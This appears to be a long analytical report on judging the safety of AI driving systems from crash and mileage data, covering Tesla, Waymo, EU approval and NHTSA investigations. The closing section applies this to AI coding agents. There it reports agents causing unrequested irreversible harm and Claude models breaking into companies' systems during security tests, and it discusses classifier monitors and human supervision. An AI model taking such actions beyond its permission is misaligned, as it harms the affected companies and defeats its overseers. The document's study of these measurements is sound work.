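Suppose the crash rates of different car models running the AI Driver typically vary by about 30 percent around their average. Even with unlimited miles in other models, the next model's rate could be anywhere from about 0.56 to 1.8 times that average. Only evidence from the new model, or a good explanation of why the models differ, could narrow the range. Estimating the variation also requires several models, each with enough crashes to measure its rate.

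Wayve's test cars should make some of this easier. Driving Vision News (2026) found that Wayve's Mach-Es in Germany were standard production cars with added sensors and a compact rack of NVIDIA processors in the boot. Wayve can also use GAIA-3 to show one scene from different cars' camera positions, which tests the effect of moving the cameras but not of changing the brakes or the supervising driver. To test all these changes together, Wayve could drive two car models on the same routes with the same trained supervisors, then compare early customer data model by model.

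Pooling also requires carmakers to share their crash and mileage data with Wayve, using the same definitions of a crash and an intervention. The brands' records would not be independent, because their cars would share the network's flaws. But if the companies quickly report a dangerous error in one brand's cars, they could warn all the others.

### What other developers disclose

NVIDIA gives outsiders more to test. It reports a score of 0.81 ± 0.01 over 910 scenarios in AlpaSim, the simulator that accompanies its open Alpamayo models, and offers 1,727 hours of driving data from 25 countries. Other researchers can repeat the test or look for situations where the model fails. However, the score is not a crash rate, and at an average of 25 miles per hour the dataset would cover only about 43,000 miles.

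Waymo faces the same problem of shared blind spots as Wayve. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) says that one foundation model underlies its driving system, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving. But Waymo can also check the simulator's predictions against more than 200 million miles of autonomous driving.

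## From supervised to driverless operation

In January 2026, after Tesla had missed its end-of-2025 target for unsupervised driving, Elon Musk said the company needed about 10 billion miles of real-world data to make it safe. He had earlier put the figure at 6 billion, according to Electrek. Tesla's customers passed 10 billion miles in May, but by then Musk had postponed unsupervised driving in their own cars to the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

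### The case for removing the driver

A very large fleet encounters rare situations often enough for a neural network to learn from them. An event that happens once in 100 million miles will happen about 100 times in 10 billion miles, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year for 60 years has less than a 1 percent chance of encountering it. If Tesla's cars record these events and the company trains on them, the network can learn from situations that hardly any human driver has faced. In the volunteer tracker's data, critical disengagements became about five times rarer between versions 13 and 14 of FSD, which fits this account.

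Tesla has also removed supervision gradually. It began its robotaxi service with a few cars in one city and a safety monitor in each, then let some cars carry passengers without a monitor, and later added more cities. As with a staged software release, an early fault would harm few people, and each stage produces evidence for the next. This gradual rollout is the best part of the case because it eventually produces driverless miles.

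### What supervised miles leave out

Musk's threshold is an amount of training data, and no amount of it can show how well the network has learned. The argument also needs the premise that the network's failures would cause few enough crashes with no driver to correct them. In the three-factor model, a supervised crash rate can't establish that premise unless we know how many failures the drivers caught.

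In Tesla's February figures, FSD (Supervised) had 0.19 major collisions per million miles and manually driven Teslas had 0.46. Suppose the network caused a tenth of the FSD collisions and other road users caused the rest. If drivers had been catching 99 percent of the network failures that would have ended in a major collision, then without drivers the network would cause 1.9 major collisions per million miles instead of 0.019, and the total would be 4.5 times the manual rate. The same crash record would imply fewer such failures if drivers had missed a larger fraction of them, but the driverless car would match manual driving only if they had missed at least 1 in 15.

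Intervention counts are more relevant because they include the failures that drivers corrected. The tracker showed one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles for version 14, while manually driven Teslas had a major or minor collision about every 486,000 miles in 2025. Even if no other driver ever hit the car, the network could match that collision rate without a driver only if fewer than 1 in 250 of those disengagements had prevented a collision.

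The customers' miles may also come from different software. Motorhead says the robotaxis use a modified version of FSD, which is presumably safer.

### Tesla's robotaxi record

Tesla's service opened in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, according to Kothari. The company began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists unsupervised service in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. In the San Francisco Bay Area, its cars still had safety drivers and ran FSD (Supervised).

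James reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026) that the unsupervised fleet had driven 380,000 miles by late July and more than a million by September 3. Motorhead puts the total at nearly 2 million by the end of September and counts 24 driverless crashes reported to NHTSA by then. None happened before May. Three happened each month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. For the earlier period, Electrek gives 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles in Austin.

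The table combines these figures. Its mileage for the driverless fleet, about 460,000 by the end of July, is an estimate based on the fleet's growth between Tesla's two announcements.

| Period | Supervision | Approximate miles | Reported crashes | Crashes per million miles | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 to February 2026 | Mostly with monitors | 800,000 | 14 | 18 | 10 to 29 |
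| January 22 to July 2026 | None in the car | 460,000 | 9 | 19 | 9 to 37 |
| August and September 2026 | None in the car | 1.5 million | 15 | 10 | 5 to 16 |

The driverless crash rate in August and September was about half the earlier rate, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles. The monthly crash count jumped in August, but the fleet was also driving much further. The drop in the rate could be due to chance. If the crash rate had been constant, the earlier period would have had nine or more of the 24 crashes about 8 percent of the time.

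Removing the monitors did not produce an obvious increase in crashes. That is modest but direct evidence for Tesla's gradual approach. The evidence would be stronger if the cities, software and operating hours had stayed the same.

Electrek called the early rate about four times the human average in similar urban conditions. The comparison is probably too harsh, because companies report many bumps that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined federal reports on automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, and judged only 22 percent of the crashes serious enough for a person to report. Applying that share to the 14 Austin crashes gives about 3.9 per million miles, close to the national rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. The right share for Tesla is probably higher, since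 a 2025 change to the federal order removed many trivial incidents. Most of the Austin miles were also still driven with monitors.

Tesla's newest total, 10 million "autonomous" miles announced on December 2, is hard to use because it may include supervised miles and no public crash count covers the same miles. Total driverless mileage grew by about 17 percent a week between late July and early September. If that growth continued, the driverless fleet would have reached about 8 million miles by December 2. If the fleet instead kept driving the same distance each day as in September, the total would be about 4 million. A reasonable guess is 4 to 10 million driverless miles.

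### "Zero notable incidents"

On Tesla's July earnings call, its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the first 380,000 unsupervised miles had no notable incidents. He said any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Compton.

Suppose "notable" covered every major and minor collision. The zero-event bound of one per 127,000 miles, or 7.9 per million, then applies to both kinds together. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features have about 2.9 major or minor collisions per million miles on urban roads. At that rate, the robotaxis would have had 0.38 × 2.9 = 1.1 collisions on average, and the chance of none would be

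e^(−1.1) = 0.33

A fleet exactly as safe as those drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of producing Tesla's result, and a fleet twice as dangerous an 11 percent chance. If "notable" meant only major collisions, drivers who have them at the ordinary urban rate would have had none about 73 percent of the time.

Elluswamy did not define "notable", and Motorhead's count for May to July includes nine driverless crashes. If Tesla leaves out crashes in which somebody hit a stationary robotaxi, it should leave similar crashes out of the human baseline. If such crashes made up half of the 2.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have had a 58 percent chance of a clean record. A stationary car can also be at fault, for example if it stopped for no reason in a moving lane.

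Elluswamy also said the result showed that cameras alone, without radar or lidar, are enough for safe driving. But the robotaxis haven't driven far enough to show whether their safety differs from that of human drivers, let alone which sensors they need.

### Remote drivers and the Cybercab

Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote operator was steering the robotaxi, three of them since Tesla began removing the monitors. In four cases, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took over. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five. In two reports, the remote operator appears only in the written description, not in the operator field.

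SAE International separates remote driving from remote assistance, in which a person advises the system but the system keeps driving. Motorhead found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Remote driving does not by itself disqualify Tesla from Level 4, as Motorhead acknowledges, but it makes "unsupervised miles" ambiguous. If people drive the cars out of situations that the network can't handle, the crash rate measures the network and its remote drivers together, and a version of the network that stops more often would need more remote drivers. To resolve this ambiguity, Tesla would have to publish how often remote drivers take control and how far they drive.

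Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, was in eight crashes within two months of entering service, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). The total includes crashes in driverless taxi service and in tests with a human test driver. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in the taxi service, at no more than about 8 km/h. Both crashes with reported injuries happened during the tests, at higher speeds.

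### Waymo's miles without a driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, without a human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Nobody in the car could have corrected a failure, so the crash rate already reflects the system's errors.

Waymo's baseline uses police-reported crashes and miles driven by passenger vehicles in the same counties. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in the Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 in the San Francisco one. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than the San Francisco benchmark, but only 66 percent fewer than the Phoenix one.

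The human baseline should also count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because a company's record counts its own cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed after 100. In 2022 the national rate was 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes. Using the crash rate would make a driverless fleet look about 1.8 times as dangerous as it is.

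In the table, the crash counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The ranges allow only for chance in those counts.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
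| Airbag in the Waymo itself | 13 | 286 | 95% | 92 to 98% |

Tesla's main statistic counts only restraints that deploy in the Tesla, and FSD's advantage might shrink if it also counted airbags in other vehicles. Waymo's advantage does shrink, as the last two rows show. Its cars look 22 times safer than human drivers by the nearest equivalent to Tesla's statistic, but only 5.5 times safer when the count includes other vehicles' airbags. One reason is probably that when a car runs into the back of a Waymo, the airbags tend to open in the car behind. Front-to-rear crashes account for 34 of the 80 crashes, and Waymo's advantage in them is only 41 percent, compared with 95 percent in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

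Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has too few miles. Its total mileage is just short of the 275 million death-free miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

### Outside checks

Waymo chose its own methods, so an independent result is valuable. Teoh and colleagues compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same places. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), they first removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which remaining crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in driverless operation, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers. Its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

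Sorting the crashes involved judgement, but the researchers would have had to wrongly exclude about 136 driverless Waymo crashes to erase the difference. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes they should, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco, but 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's newer Austin data cover 21 million miles and show 84 percent fewer injury crashes, so the early Austin result, which also included less serious crashes, may have been bad luck.

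Insurance claims offer another check, since they don't depend on anyone's definition of a reportable crash. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found nine property-damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Those were 88 and 92 percent fewer than for human drivers in the same areas. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage. Because there were only two injury claims, the true reduction in injury claims relative to the general population could plausibly be anywhere from 71 to 99 percent.

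### Objections to Waymo's comparison

Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Waymo replies that it must report every crash with an alleged injury or an airbag deployment, and that anyone can download its mileage and the list of federal reports behind each result. Outsiders can therefore repeat the calculation, which they can't do with Tesla's figures. They still rely on Waymo to report its crashes and miles honestly.

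Another objection is that Waymo's cars often travel empty, which could lower the injury count. But this doesn't affect whether airbags deploy, and the reduction in crashes where an airbag deployed in any vehicle is also 82 percent.

Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for unreported crashes using the same national estimate that Tesla cites, which is that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. That estimate may not fit the cities where Waymo operates. Without the adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such adjustment.

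Waymo also can't match its mileage to human mileage by time of day, because the human data are annual averages. Its current cities have almost no snow. Its baseline is the average driver rather than a careful one. Waymo defends this as the right comparison for measuring its effect on today's roads, and says it lacks the mileage data to calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

Finally, the crash record pools many software releases. Waymo argues that splitting it would leave too few crashes in each part, and that recent miles dominate the total. Waymo evaluates each candidate release against acceptance criteria set out in its safety case, and uses the crash record only later, to check whether that process works. Waymo had to decide to remove the driver before it could collect any of these miles, so the record can't have justified the original decision.

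Some earlier evidence came from simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such tests examine driverless behaviour directly, but they cover only crashes that humans had, and their accuracy depends on how well the simulator reproduces those crashes.

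### What Tesla can borrow

Waymo's crash rate is evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. It provides almost no evidence about how often Tesla's will crash, because Waymo's system is built differently, with lidar and a rule-based safety layer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* argues that even Waymo's own experience may not carry over fully to a new city or release. Tesla can still use Waymo's method.

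Motorhead mentions one injury among the driverless Tesla crashes, and the injured person was hospitalized. If it was the only one in nearly 2 million miles, the rate is 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, with an interval from almost zero to 2.8. This does not clearly show that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than local drivers. The interval is below Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, 3.25, but that figure includes an adjustment for unreported crashes. Without the adjustment, the benchmark is 2.2, which is inside the interval. The benchmark also reflects the Austin districts where Waymo drives, while Tesla's miles come from six metropolitan areas. Waymo's own rate in Austin is 0.52, so the interval is consistent with Tesla being as safe as Waymo or more than five times as dangerous.

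If the human rate is 3.25 and Tesla's true rate is half that, Kalra and Paddock's formula requires about 4 million driverless miles to demonstrate an improvement. Tesla has probably driven that far. To make the comparison, it would have to publish its driverless miles for each city and month, every injury crash over those miles, and the distance that remote operators drove.

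## How regulators have judged the evidence

In Europe, a carmaker needs official approval before customers can use a new driver-assistance system. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA looks for defects once the cars are on the road. Regulators in both places have examined FSD (Supervised), and they have asked less about its average crash rate than about particular behaviours, such as speeding or continuing to drive when glare blinds the cameras.

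### Regulation 171 and the five exemptions

UN Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems such as FSD. It restricts the manoeuvres a system may start on its own, limits how hard the car may corner, and requires the system to ask drivers to put their hands on the wheel.

Tesla gives three reasons why FSD can't fully comply. It objects to deterministic rules, and it says the regulation would forbid some safe manoeuvres and restrict when people could use the system. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a car with a learned driving system can still respect a fixed limit, and Tesla later lowered FSD's maximum speed at regulators' request. The main disagreement is about behaviour that Tesla wants to keep.

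Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858 offers a way around such conflicts by letting a member state grant an exemption for technology that the common rules do not yet cover, according to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*. The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as the rules require. The exemption applies only in that country until others recognise it or the EU extends it to all members. Tesla asked for five exemptions, each with its own evidence.

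| What Tesla wants FSD to be allowed to do | Some of Tesla's evidence |
|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself on highways without asking for hands on the wheel, if a camera can see the driver | 99 percent fewer minor collisions in highway lane changes |
| Do the same on other roads | 95 percent fewer minor collisions in lane changes there |
| Start manoeuvres even if the car has just warned the driver about inattention | A request to look at the road came shortly before only 0.6 percent of lane changes |
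| Corner harder than the regulation allows | 55 to 75 percent fewer hard-cornering events than manual drivers |
| Exceed the speed limit to match traffic | In 98 percent of high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median of surrounding traffic |

The first four rows rely largely on North American data. The evidence for the third and fourth exemptions shows that FSD rarely changes lanes with an inattentive driver and rarely corners hard, but it doesn't show how dangerous those occasions are, which is what a regulator needs to know. Even 0.6 percent of the 513 million lane changes in Tesla's study is about 3 million.

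The speed study has a similar gap. It covers 708 randomly chosen European samples in which FSD exceeded the detected limit. Driving at the median speed of nearby traffic may avoid some conflicts with faster cars, but that speed can be above the limit, and the study did not compare crashes at the two speeds.

### What the Dutch authority tested

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved FSD on April 10, 2026, after more than 18 months of assessment. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including busy city traffic and extreme weather. Tesla's part of the programme included more than 13,000 customer ride-alongs and 4,500 track scenarios, according to Electrek.

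RDW also audited Tesla's data. It checked whether the records were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its own data experts reviewed the statistical analysis. Researchers who rely on Tesla's public totals can't make these checks, so the audit is an advantage of the European route.

RDW compared data from 1.8 million km driven in Europe by test vehicles with FSD to data from the newest Teslas without it. Collision counts alone could not have justified approval, because even zero collisions over so short a distance would be weak evidence. RDW must therefore have relied mostly on other evidence, such as track results, takeovers or surrogate measures, but it has not published which.

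In April, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". By June, it called FSD "at least as safe". Both times, it gave the strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. The weaker claim is enough for Article 39, which requires only equivalence. But it doesn't mean that FSD is safer than a person driving unaided, and it is much weaker than a claim that FSD meets the standard of a careful and competent driver, which Britain will use for self-driving cars.

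RDW also warned that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, which is a good reason not to apply the North American collision rates that fill much of Tesla's dashboard to Europe. RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on "marketing claims or external statistics" (*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*, 2026). But Tesla had sent RDW a link to its American safety report in 2024, and it sent Swedish regulators a presentation with its sevenfold claim soon after the Dutch approval.

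### Evidence that outsiders can't see

RDW has not released its test results. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* describes emails in which Tesla pressed for confidentiality from late 2024. In April 2025 a Tesla employee asked for confirmation that RDW would "never" release one document. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets and has a duty to protect manufacturers' information.

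Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, saw no reason to keep details of the tests and FSD's performance secret. Carsten has the better argument, because RDW could publish the scenarios it used and the number that FSD failed without revealing how the network works, and it did not explain to Reuters how such details would expose trade secrets.

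Norway's road authority has seen some of the Dutch data. It told Reuters that these data differ from the statistics on Tesla's website, and it has told drivers that Tesla's published figures make the cars look safer than the regulators' data do. Both statements support RDW's statement that it used different evidence. They also suggest that FSD's measured benefit in Europe is smaller than Tesla advertises, though nobody outside the authorities can tell how much smaller.

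The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety advocacy group, objects to the substance of the approval as well as the secrecy. In its letter to RDW, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC said that FSD appears to go beyond even the forthcoming amendments to Regulation 171, which already worried the group. Its main concern is that the system combines hands-off driving with manoeuvres it starts itself. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), ETSC also criticises a process in which a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in cities across Europe. An ETSC spokesperson told Reuters that Tesla should give its data to a university for independent verification.

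### Why member states disagreed

By the end of November, 12 of the EU's 27 countries, including the Netherlands, had approved FSD nationally, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. These approvals build on RDW's assessment, so they are not 12 independent findings of safety. The Czech Ministry of Transport's *Když RDW schválilo FSD Supervised, proč to ČR prostě nepřevezme hned?* says the ministry's review checks whether the function suits Czech law and traffic and does not repeat the tests.

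The most disputed feature was a setting that let drivers choose a speed up to 50 percent above the limit. Sweden, France, Croatia and ETSC raised concerns about it, according to IT之家's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The countries' other reasons differed, as the table shows.

| Country | Position | Reasons or conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | Announced in May that it aimed to approve FSD | American data showing "a very significant drop in accidents" |
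| Italy | Recognised the Dutch approval in November | Its deputy prime minister announced support after talking to Elon Musk |
| Germany | Offered to vote yes on two conditions | A new name and a limit of 10 percent on the speed setting |
| France | Opposed FSD in July, announced its own tests in September, and promised on December 4 to vote yes | Lower speeds and better driver monitoring |
| Sweden | Raised doubts | Speeding, and a wish to judge "the overall evidence" |
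| Finland | Praised many of FSD's decisions but raised doubts | Steep, winding roads, and whether drivers can recover from a sudden mistake |

Greece found American crash data persuasive, although RDW had said the two versions of the software were not comparable. Finland asked the most useful question for a Level 2 system, which is whether drivers can cope with the network's mistakes. A low crash rate shows that they usually have so far, but not that they could cope with a sudden mistake on a mountain road.

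Tesla responded to the objections in the autumn. It renamed the system, cut the maximum speed offset to 10 percent above the limit, and made the offset reset to zero each time the car starts. Above 130 km/h, drivers now have to hold the wheel, and warnings about inattention come earlier. RDW approved the new name and the other changes it had assessed. According to IT之家, RDW concluded that the speed changes would not make the car drive worse.

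Even without a crash study, there is reason to prefer the lower speed setting, because it shortens stopping distances. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the old setting allowed 75 km/h. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 52 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 32 metres from 55 km/h. The change also makes it easier to argue that the new version is no more dangerous than the old one, since it mainly removes a risky option. If Tesla was right that matching faster traffic prevents crashes, the lower setting could lead to some crashes, but Tesla's speed study did not measure this effect.

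### The vote on December 15

EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 countries representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The responsible committee discussed FSD at two earlier meetings without voting. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the agenda for the October 6 meeting allowed only 25 minutes of further discussion. The next opportunity to vote is December 15.

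France's change of position makes approval much more likely. France and Germany have about a third of the EU's population, so together with Sweden and Finland they could have blocked it. If every country that has approved FSD nationally votes yes, France and Germany would bring the total to 14, one short of the 15 countries needed.

Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that a rejection would also invalidate the national approvals. Jakobi says they would end after six months. He also reports that the European Commission said, in a letter about the draft decision, that all parties still considered technical changes necessary before approval.

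### Monitoring after approval

RDW normally requires reports once a year but has asked Tesla for monthly ones. It can investigate further or impose measures on the company. France has also asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and prompt attention to drivers' feedback.

Monthly crash counts can reveal only large changes in the collision rate. In the month to August 24, FSD covered about 36 million km in the five European countries for which Tesla published figures. At its average collision rate since April, it would have about four collisions over that distance. If RDW investigated whenever a month had nine or more, it would miss a doubling of the rate about half the time. Descriptions of individual incidents are therefore more useful to RDW than the monthly rate.

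RDW's findings also depend on which incidents it counts. In June, it said that FSD had covered about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Tesla's figures show three collisions in nearly the same distance. RDW may have had good reasons to exclude them, for example if other drivers caused them, but it did not define "relevant". In November, it said that no relevant incident since April had required it to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026).

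### The American route and the Autopilot recall

NHTSA can order a recall if it finds a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk. It did not have to decide whether FSD was safe enough to sell.

NHTSA opened its largest Tesla investigation, into Autopilot, in August 2021 after Teslas using the system had hit stopped emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and analysed 467 of them in detail. In 211 of those, the front of the Tesla had hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. At least 13 of the crashes were fatal and involved apparent misuse of the system.

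NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than 2 million cars and added warnings through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the update was enough, partly because updated cars had also crashed. Tesla published favourable crash rates for Autopilot during much of this period, but average crash rates could not show whether drivers were failing to respond to visible hazards.

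### Two investigations of FSD

The first FSD investigation concerns poor visibility. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 after four crashes and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. By the time of the upgrade, NHTSA had linked nine incidents, one of them fatal, to the problem and was examining six more crashes.

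FSD is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs its cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it did not detect the problem or warn the driver until just before impact, according to a passage quoted by Briefly. In several, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine incidents, Just Auto reports.

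In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by August 12. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026) reports that the requests cover an internal document about radar, 15 marketing statements, and a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall.

The second investigation, into traffic violations, began in October 2025 and covers about 2.88 million cars. In six of the crashes first reported, a Tesla using FSD drove through a red light and hit another vehicle, according to Reuters. By December 2025 the number of reports had grown from 58 to 80: 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and four from the media, according to EVmagz. Some of the increase may be due to publicity, so it doesn't show that violations became more common. NHTSA asked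 Tesla that month how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings.

### Patterns that an average can hide

Suppose all nine low-visibility crashes were among the 830 major collisions that Tesla reported in its first 4.4 billion North American miles. Removing them would lower the collision rate by about 1 percent, which is well within random variation. But if cameras were badly impaired on 1 mile in 2,000, the nine crashes happened in 2.2 million miles, a rate of 4.1 per million miles, or about 22 times the average. The 1-in-2,000 figure is invented, but the example shows how a serious flaw can have almost no effect on the overall rate.

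The location of failures can also reveal a pattern. Several of the first reports of traffic violations came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland. If 58 reports were scattered at random among the roughly 300,000 junctions with traffic lights in the United States, the chance that any two would share a junction would be about 0.5 percent. Busy junctions make a coincidence somewhat more likely, but repeated failures at one place strongly suggest that something there causes the network's errors. Engineers can study the signals there and try to reproduce the error, even without knowing how many cars passed through safely.

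Testing before approval would probably not have revealed the visibility problem through a crash. Customers had driven roughly 8 billion miles by early 2026, with nine such crashes, or about one per 900 million miles. At that rate, the 1.8 million km in RDW's assessment would have had about a 1 in 800 chance of including one. RDW could find such a flaw more easily by recreating the conditions on a test track, for example by driving towards a stopped vehicle with the sun low behind it.

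NHTSA can discover hazards that nobody thought to test, but only after people have encountered them, and its investigations are slow. It upgraded its visibility inquiry seventeen months after opening it. Tesla moved FSD from version 12.5 to version 14 in that time, so NHTSA also has to establish which versions have the flaw and which cars have received an update.

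## What driving statistics can teach about AI agents

An AI agent is a language model with tools for actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. As with driving networks, nobody can show that an agent is safe by reading its weights, so companies point to records of use. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most subscribers to its coding agent, Claude Code. Previously, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. In auto mode, a classifier, a program that sorts safe actions from dangerous ones, checks each action.

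Hightower (2026), in *Claude Code*, a newsletter on AI tools, writes that many drivers think they are safer than full self-driving (FSD) although the data show the opposite. Hightower claims that auto mode is likewise safer than a developer approving commands. But FSD's record comes from cars with a supervising driver, while auto mode removes most human checks.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) argues that the main problem in two crashes, one involving an Uber test car and the other a Tesla, was how people used the safety features, not whether the features worked. American investigators blamed the Uber crash on the company's "inadequate safety culture". By the paper's reasoning, a record of an AI agent's errors is incomplete without a record of how people supervise it.

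### What replaces the mile

Agents have no natural unit of exposure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single actions, by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, but could not reliably link the calls into sessions. In Claude Code, it could follow whole sessions and measure turns, the stretches of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. A failure rate per turn gives a 45-second turn and a 45-minute turn the same weight.

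Counting accidents per action has a different flaw, which is that the rate falls when an agent divides the same work into more actions. Suppose an agent causes one accident in 10,000 jobs and takes 20 actions per job. If a new version takes 40 smaller actions per job and causes just as many accidents, its accident rate per action halves.

Most actions also carry little risk. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify the sampled calls, and only 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. If none of the million calls had caused harm, the rule of three would put the harm rate below 1 in 330,000 for all actions, but only below 1 in 2,700 for irreversible ones.

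### Counting harm without a crash sensor

A Tesla records a sudden change of speed, but no sensor detects when an agent deletes the wrong data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used a model to grade harm from 0, for a reversible local change, to 10, for irreversible damage across a company. Deleting rows from a live customer database scored 7. The sessions were from May and June 2026, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and included only those that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged. Among these, 6.3 percent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of auto-mode sessions contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

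These percentages are harm rates for flagged sessions only. Suppose the system flags 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer. If all the serious harm is in flagged sessions, it occurs in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto-mode sessions, which reverses the comparison. Users also choose which mode to use, as drivers choose when to engage FSD.

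Even finding serious incidents can be difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but it missed the fourth because the search left out the set of tests in which it occurred. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second search included many transcripts in which the model had no chance to break into anything, so neither figure is a usable rate for ordinary use.

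The human baseline is missing too. A company choosing between an agent and a programmer would want to know how often programmers doing the same work destroy data or leak secrets, but there is no equivalent of federal crash and mileage statistics for those mistakes. Anthropic instead compared auto mode with people *reviewing* an agent's commands, which helps a company choose a setting but not decide whether to use an agent at all.

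### Users as the fallback

Anthropic has published several measures of how people supervise Claude Code.

| Measure | Result | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approved | 97% | Ordinary use |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% | Ordinary use |
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions | Users who joined after September 19, 2025 |
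| Turns that users interrupted | 5% for new users; about 9% for experienced ones | Ordinary use |
| Dangerous commands that people refused | 13.6% | One planted command for each of 1,053 paid testers |

The 97 percent approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands if 1 in 1,000 were dangerous. The planted commands are more informative because they measure the share of failures that the supervisor misses. That share is very hard to measure in cars, but Anthropic could stage failures safely by changing the text of a request without running the command.

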